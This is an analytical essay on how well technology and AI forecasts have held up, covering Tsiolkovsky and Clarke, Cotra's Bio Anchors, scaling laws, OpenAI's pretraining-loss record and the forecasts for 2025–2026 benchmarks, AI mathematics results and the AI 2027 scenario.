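Someone can refute a possibility claim, though, by showing that the design breaks a known law of physics or that a calculation is wrong. A more specific design gives more chances to do so. In 2023, titotal and a commenter, kokotajlod, exchanged probabilities that illustrate this. For a self-copying, general-purpose factory made of diamond-like material, titotal gave 0 to 10% and kokotajlod about 80%. Both gave about 95% when they allowed any material and asked only for something more impressive than existing life, because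 that broader claim rules out so little.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends partly on what people will discover, and nobody can know that in advance. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To make the prediction, this person has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it.

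Applied to a discovery, the argument has three premises:

1. To predict a discovery in detail is to state what the discoverer will learn.
2. Anyone who can state this, with good reason to believe it, already knows it.
3. What someone already knows is no longer waiting to be discovered.

The first premise is true of predictions "in detail", but most forecasts contain much less detail. A mathematician in 1990 could have correctly forecast, without knowing any of the proof, that someone would prove Fermat's last theorem by 2000. The second premise is the weakest for technology, because knowing what a machine must do is different from knowing how to make it. The third is close to a definition.

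A forecast of minimum performance therefore still holds, provided that the known physics it follows from applies in the new conditions. A forecast of a maximum is riskier, because someone may find a way round its assumptions. In 1873 Ernst Abbe calculated that light microscopes could not separate details closer than about half a wavelength, roughly 200 nanometres. His optics were correct, but researchers later separated finer details by making neighbouring molecules glow at different times.

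Popper's argument doesn't rule out cost forecasts either. The 2013 forecast of solar prices did not include which improvements engineers would make. Unknown discoveries were part of its random shocks. Such discoveries can make the error very large, as a new kind of sequencing machine did for DNA, but they don't make the forecast logically impossible. Popper allowed that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

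The argument rules out a complete recipe for a nanofactory that depends on unknown chemistry. Drexler therefore couldn't be expected to give Smalley the full list of reactions, because chemists still had to find out which ones worked. But the argument didn't rule out forecasting how many working reactions would be known by a given year.

### Rockets, satellites and forgotten failures

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends exploratory engineering with two historical successes. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence. Its first example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one left the atmosphere. He used the equation

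Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. Orbit requires about 8 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so a rocket has to start out about six times as heavy as it ends up, ignoring gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder gives about 1, and the ratio rises to almost 3,000.

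The positive half of this result required only one workable fuel. The negative half was true of gunpowder but not of all solid fuels. In 1970 Japan launched its first satellite on a rocket that burned only solid fuel, after chemists had found better solid fuels and engineers had learned to stack rockets in stages.

The second example is Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal to relay radio and telephone signals through three satellites that stay fixed above the equator. Nobody put such a satellite in place until about 19 years later. Clarke expected people to live aboard the satellites. Like Drexler's mechanical computer, his design could be wrong in such details and still show what was possible.

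Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to make its point, and that the record might look "far less rosy" if we could see all the failed attempts. One such attempt is Robert Bussard's 1960 design for a starship that would scoop up hydrogen from space and fuse it for power. Later calculations showed that compressing the hydrogen would waste far more energy than fusing it released. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online post based on reading many old predictions, gives the impression that futurists did much better on feasibility than on timing or social effects. But it gives no count, and a commenter warned that only systematically chosen predictions could support that conclusion. Nobody has listed exploratory designs before knowing which ones worked, so the method's success rate is unknown.

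Epoch AI also proposes extending the method by having researchers define a future technology, make explicit assumptions about the abilities of AI systems, and estimate how long those systems would take to develop it. This would forecast when the technology will arrive, conditional on the assumptions, and neither historical success is evidence that anyone can make such a forecast. Tsiolkovsky's equation contains no date, and Clarke guessed in a letter to a magazine in early 1945 that such satellites were perhaps half a century away.

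## Computing power and pretraining loss: measuring what goes into AI

Human-level AI has never been sold, so forecasters have no price trend to extend, and a physics argument that it is possible gives no date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, for which there is historical data.

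### From computing power to a date

Developers count computing power in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ of them to train. Cotra's method has four steps:

1. Project how many operations the largest training run could afford each year, from the money companies will spend and the price of computation.
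2. Multiply by algorithmic progress, because better training methods get the same result from fewer operations. The product is called effective compute.
3. Estimate how many operations transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020.
4. Find the year in which effective compute reaches that number.

No data existed for the third step, so Cotra used estimates from biology. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity fall in between, and depend on how long the network has to work at a task before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded.

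Cotra weighted these anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's effective compute. This chance reached 50% in the early 2050s. The estimate was so uncertain that even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, the two extreme anchors would give dates 17 years apart.

In 2023, GPT-4 probably used about twenty times as much computing power as the childhood anchor, the lowest of these figures, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. That counts against the childhood anchor, but Cotra had given it only 5% of the weight, and nobody can test the other anchors yet.

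### The parameter that was wrong

According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. The post compares her date with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, because the outcome isn't known yet. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022.

The inputs are easier to grade. The post relies on a report card by John Crox, who in 2025 compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for later years. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs. Her large error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI puts the gain at 200%, a factor of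 3.0. Computing power itself grows 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold.

Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243, so the error in this one parameter compounded to a factor of 65. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹⁰ times the effective compute of 2020. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, reaching that level takes 10/log₁₀(10.7) = 9.7 years. With Cotra's 30% and everything else unchanged, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and reaching it takes 15 years.

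Five years is well short of twenty, but the error matters more later in the projection. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would grow no faster than the economy once it reached 1% of American GDP. After that, if a dollar buys 33% more computation each year and the economy grows by 3%, affordable computing power grows by only 37% a year. Each further thousandfold increase in effective compute then takes 12 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 5 at Epoch AI's.

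Cotra's main source for the 30% was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The last needed 44 times fewer operations than the first to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered the estimate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test and that progress towards transformative AI would be slower.

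Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of test. Matching a 2012 model was an easy task with little left to improve, and later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The choice of test explains most of the error, but Cotra's adjustment was also in the wrong direction and accounts for about a third of the distance between 30% and 200% on a logarithmic scale. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this component and that it left "massive room for judgment".

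A better estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress might not have been enough, because the rate depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little or even do harm in small runs but help a great deal in large ones. Two careful teams studying the same innovations over the same years could therefore report different rates if their training runs differed in size.

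### Scaling laws

Bio Anchors depended on AI continuing to improve as developers used more computing power. The best evidence for this in 2020 came from scaling laws, which describe how a model's pretraining loss falls as the model grows.

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. Pretraining loss is the average loss per token, which developers usually measure on text kept out of the training data.

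Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the central finding as a power law, in which loss falls predictably with the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. One common version is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Computing power enters indirectly, since training takes about 6*ND* operations.

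When DeepMind published its Chinchilla model in 2022, its researchers estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For that model, and for one with ten times as much of both, the formula gives:

- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94
- ten times the parameters and data: 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The second model uses a hundred times as much computing power, which roughly halves the part of the loss above the floor, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would remove only about 0.06. If computing power grows at a steady rate and the methods stay the same, loss should therefore fall more and more slowly.

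### Predicting a large run from small ones

A large training run is expensive, so laboratories first train a series of small models with the same methods, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the large model's loss. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes how researchers predicted the model's final loss on a sample of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it was very accurate.

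That extrapolation is huge in size but covers only months. OpenAI had already chosen the methods and the budget, which a forecaster in 2013 would have had to predict.

OpenAI could not predict what GPT-4 would be able to do from the loss alone. Its researchers could extrapolate the success rate on a selected set of coding problems, using further measurements on those problems. But on one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

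One difficulty is that small improvements compound. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row, each a single token, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 99% completes 37% of such proofs, while a model with a probability of 99.9% completes 90%. The second model's average loss on those steps is only 0.009 lower, which would barely show in an average over all kinds of text.

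The average also doesn't show which predictions have improved. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, 2025) describes a stage of training in which improving on some examples makes the model worse at others. Two models with the same loss may therefore have different strengths.

Pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful work, such as solving a problem or writing a program that runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that this loss doesn't depend on the second stage. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic and led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report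 on his article, gives figures for four OpenAI models, including a score from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two have almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3, so ranking the models by loss would put them in the wrong order.

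### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that laboratories should use the measure to compare models and set common safety limits. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's.

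GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. When OpenAI began giving open mathematics problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, the model produced groundbreaking results. The rise from 40% to 47% would have given a forecaster no reason to expect new mathematics, and Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

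The lower loss may not have caused the mathematical results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that loss and ability would be correlated anyway if everything about the models was improving over time. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, though the models became far more capable.

Two days after the record came out, Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Denain published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data for 13 models fit two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

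A forecaster who knew the losses would have had trouble choosing which trend to extend. Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and GPT-4o's in May 2024, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.904, or about 0.057 a year. At that rate, it would have reached 0.76 in late 2026, which is about right. But the slower trend that Cotra and Denain fitted to the whole period up to early 2026 does not reach 0.76 until late 2030. The additional data would have made the forecast worse because most of it came from a lull.

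Part of the pattern could come from how OpenAI measures loss. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about an artefact, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens contained 5% more code on average, a loss of 0.904 per token would equal 0.861 on the old scale. The earlier fall would then be steeper than it looks, and the acceleration smaller. But the change in tokens came in 2024, so it can't alone explain a break in 2026.

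OpenAI's newer models might also have become better at predicting OpenAI's code in particular. This is somewhat less likely to be the full explanation because Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same sample with the same tokens, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft has long had close ties to OpenAI, so a model from an unconnected laboratory would be a better check.

### Loss for a given effort and loss by a given year

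Scaling laws give the loss that a developer should expect from a given model size, amount of data and method. They contain no dates, so the acceleration doesn't refute them. To predict the loss in a particular year, a forecaster also has to predict how much computing power companies will use for pretraining by then and how much their methods will improve. Cotra had to predict the same two things in 2020.

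Companies had reasons to hold back on pretraining before 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the growth in compute from one GPT to the next would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and might have occupied half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Reinforcement learning offered gains for less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI still expected pretraining to grow again with GPT-6. The later fall in loss fits that forecast, though they had not predicted its size.

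OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests more specifically that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a delayed result of earlier work, and extending it for a decade would be a mistake. The timing fits this explanation, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the computing power used for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

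Better methods can greatly improve models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, so most of these much stronger models used less than five times as much computation. A forecaster who had assumed that methods would stay as they were in 2023 and projected only computing power would have badly underestimated them.

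Even with the methods fixed, nobody can calculate the effective compute behind OpenAI's losses without knowing the floor. Suppose a hundredfold increase in computing power halves the distance to the floor, as with Chinchilla. Reducing the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.90 to 0.76 then takes about 18 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5, but about 3,000 times if it is 0.7. OpenAI doesn't know the floor, and expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it.

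Loss for a given amount of computing power is still the more predictable of the two quantities. Laboratories have forecast it accurately across a ten-thousandfold range of computing power, whereas the trend by date changed sevenfold within four years of data. But those forecasts looked only months ahead and used a known method, so they are not evidence that anyone in 2016 could have predicted the loss of a 2026 model.

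Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months on the recent trend, or in almost three years on the earlier one. OpenAI will be able to measure when a model reaches that loss, but Pachocki doesn't name a capability to test it for.

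## AI forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters, unlike Pachocki, have forecast specific capabilities, with numbers and dates, and many of those forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026. Nearly all looked only a year or two ahead. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. It concludes that almost everyone expected AI to progress too slowly. This is clearly right about mathematics, but forecasts on some other measures were close, and those on public opinion erred in the opposite direction.

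### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The survey behind AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. About half of the survey was about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of the 421 respondents with the actual outcomes.

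| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
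| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This is a good record for benchmarks. A forecast of no change would have been far less accurate on four of the five. The exception is SWE-bench, where it would have missed by 9 points and the respondents missed by 7. The respondents were also somewhat lucky, because OpenAI announced o3 halfway through the survey. That raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so those who answered afterward had less of the year's progress left to predict.

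On public concern, "no change" beat the forecasters easily. They expected it to rise about fivefold and it rose by about half.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. Nobody could grade a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

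Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were no more accurate than those of the other respondents.

### Why scores out of 100 mislead

A more varied group did worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

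Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists forecast lower scores. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, went out of date even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast within weeks. This result is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the four best models before it had each solved one. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025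 at 53%.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. They expected the top score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to rise from about 7% to about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated progress on making image recognition resist deliberate tampering.

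Benchmark scores are hard to forecast partly because a percentage rises unevenly even when the underlying ability improves steadily. If a benchmark has a few easy problems, a few extremely hard ones and many in between, an improving model solves the easy ones first, and its score hardly moves. When it reaches the problems of medium difficulty, a small improvement lets it solve many more. Near 100%, the score rises slowly again because few problems remain. A straight line fitted to the early scores therefore predicts too little for the middle period, and one fitted to the middle period soon passes 100%.

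Todd admits to a version of this error. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Doubling can't continue past 50%, so a better method is to extend the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of problems solved. FrontierMath went from 2% to 40.7% between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Continuing for nine more months gives:

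- a straight line in *p*: 70%
- a straight line in log-odds: 91%
- the actual score: 94%

The correction looks very accurate here, but its accuracy depends on the starting point. If the forecaster starts from o3's 24% instead of 2%, the two methods give 53% and 55%, both far too low. Changing the scale removes the distortion from the ceiling, but the forecaster still has to choose which past period to extrapolate from.

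Forecasters who use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has no ceiling, also have to decide which trend to extend. The index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends.

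Forecasts of benchmark scores are useful only over short periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 may well prove accurate, but by then we will learn very little about AI from the score.

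### The length of task an AI system can finish

METR also has a measure with no upper limit, the task time horizon. It is the length of software task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A three-hour horizon at 80% means that the system succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled person three hours, not that it works for three hours.

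The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts collected from 20 April to 11 May. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the achievement to April. Some panellists' forecasts for the end of the year therefore roughly matched what a model could do when they made them.

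The experts' figure implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or a doubling about every seven months, which matched METR's estimate of the trend since 2019. METR had found a doubling time of about four months for more recent models, which gives 6.4 hours over the same period. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he thought this was on track.

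Like the benchmark forecasters, the panel had to choose between an old trend and a new one. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months, starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, it will reach eight hours in under six months.

### Mathematics, decades early

The largest miss was a forecast of when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues on this question, and it reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054.

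On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, the proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and within a week it had passed a series of independent checks by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

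The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, and it had moved later since the previous survey. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports the 2023 survey's answer as 27 years, or about 2050. Over the same year, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved closer, from 2047 to 2042. The typical respondent seems to have expected machines to outperform human workers in general nearly a decade before they produced a famous proof. The two forecasts are compatible, since human mathematicians had not solved these problems either, but the gap suggests that people answered the two questions largely separately.

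Other forecasters were less far off. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. They gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. One miss doesn't prove poor calibration, but both forecasts for 2027 have very poor Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.86. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a July 2025 prediction of the advance, but so many people were making predictions that somebody was likely to get it right.

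Mathematicians had no obvious advantage in forecasting AI's progress in their field. In February 2026, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026) quoted Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, telling a student that the subject was "actually quite 'safe'". Hairer gave no date or test, so nobody can mark his statement wrong. Seven months later, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration accepting that AI models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

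Even after a clear event, whether a forecast question resolves depends on its wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude, and journals can take years to review a long proof. LEAP's question requires only substantial help from AI, so the same two results resolve it immediately.

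### The pace of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes AI development month by month until superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives at the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, compares the pace of real events with the scenario's. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they take twice as long as predicted.

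OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario AI 2027 came out in April 2025. AI 2027 projected that the leading AI company would reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the projected pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. A preliminary estimate in July, based on more data, was about 75%. The February figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

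A made-up example shows how the same grades can give such different overall scores. Suppose one category has six predictions, all exactly on schedule (100%), and two others have one prediction each, both at 40%. The mean across the eight predictions is 85% and the median is 100%, but the mean across the three categories is 60%. Averaging by category has the advantage that six measures of the same thing don't count as six successes, but someone has to choose the categories, and a different choice could change the result.

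The choice of pace estimate changes the scenario's end date by up to a year and a half. In April 2025, the scenario's date for superintelligence, the end of 2027, was 33 months away. At a constant 84% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2028, at 65% in mid-2029, and at 58% in early 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect a constant pace, because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow, and their adjusted estimate runs to mid-2030.

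The scenario's prediction was hard to establish for one measure, METR's time horizon. The time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error. It was growing at 104% of the pace implied by the scenario's underlying model.

A pace below 100% does not by itself make the scenario a bad forecast. Todd points out that the scenario described the events its writers thought most likely, which may differ from their median forecast. If long delays are more plausible than equally large accelerations, the median date is later than the most likely one. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

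### Revenue, use at work and the economy

Forecasters also underestimated revenue, though by a factor of about two or less. These figures are annualised, which means recent revenue is scaled up to a full year. Every row except the first comes from Todd or from Lifland and Kokotajlo.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
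| *AI 2027*: OpenAI, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The AI Digest survey's revenue forecast missed by a factor of two over only one year, while the ten-year forecast of solar panel prices for 2023 missed by a factor of 1.3. Part of the survey's error came from an old starting figure. Its $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated past growth of two or three times a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is too low because revenue grew 4.8 times.

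Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, but by October he suspected that this was too high.

Forecasts of AI use at work came closer. Most forecasters on LEAP expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. The share had been about 4% in late 2024, so they in effect predicted no change, but it rose by roughly two fifths. The median expert's forecast for 2030 is 18% of working hours, which requires growth of about 26% a year, slower than in 2025. Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027 implies faster growth than the median expert's.

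Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there have been none. This is the best result in his review but also the least informative, because nothing in the 2024 statistics pointed to a large effect, and anyone who assumed that the economy would carry on as before was also right. The forecasters put no number on "large", and a modest effect could be present but impossible to separate from the effects of interest rates or trade policy. Bolder forecasts can't be checked yet. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which economists, technologists and forecasters considered several scenarios for 2030. In the fastest scenarios, growth could rise to levels last seen around the Second World War while a smaller share of people work.

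### What one or two years can show about decades

The misses on benchmarks, task length and mathematics probably share a cause. Epoch AI links the faster trend to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anyone who expected the slower trend to return would have forecast too low on all three measures.

Todd's timing also biases the comparison toward forecasts that were too low. He wrote in October 2026, when a year-end forecast could already have been exceeded but couldn't be shown to be too high until 31 December. Of his own forecasts, he flags only the $225 billion one as possibly too high, and a review in January may find more.

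Even so, errors in a growth rate compound here as they did in Bio Anchors. In April 2026, forecasts for December based on doubling times of seven and four months differed by a factor of less than two. Over ten years, forecasts based on the same doubling times differ by a factor of more than 7,000. The experts on LEAP could not reliably tell which of the two trends was holding with eight months to go, and a forecaster in 2016 would have had to foresee the change from one to the other.

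Long-range dates from the same kinds of experts have been unstable too. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the AI Impacts medians for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The median moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone. In the 2024 survey, the median for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied to that survey, and it probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less, but neither problem explains the gap between two questions in the same survey.

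LEAP has tried to make distant questions checkable by asking panellists to predict what the panel will later agree on. It described a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose it as the best match for events. The experts' average answer was 23%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* misreported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, could have given nearly the same answer.

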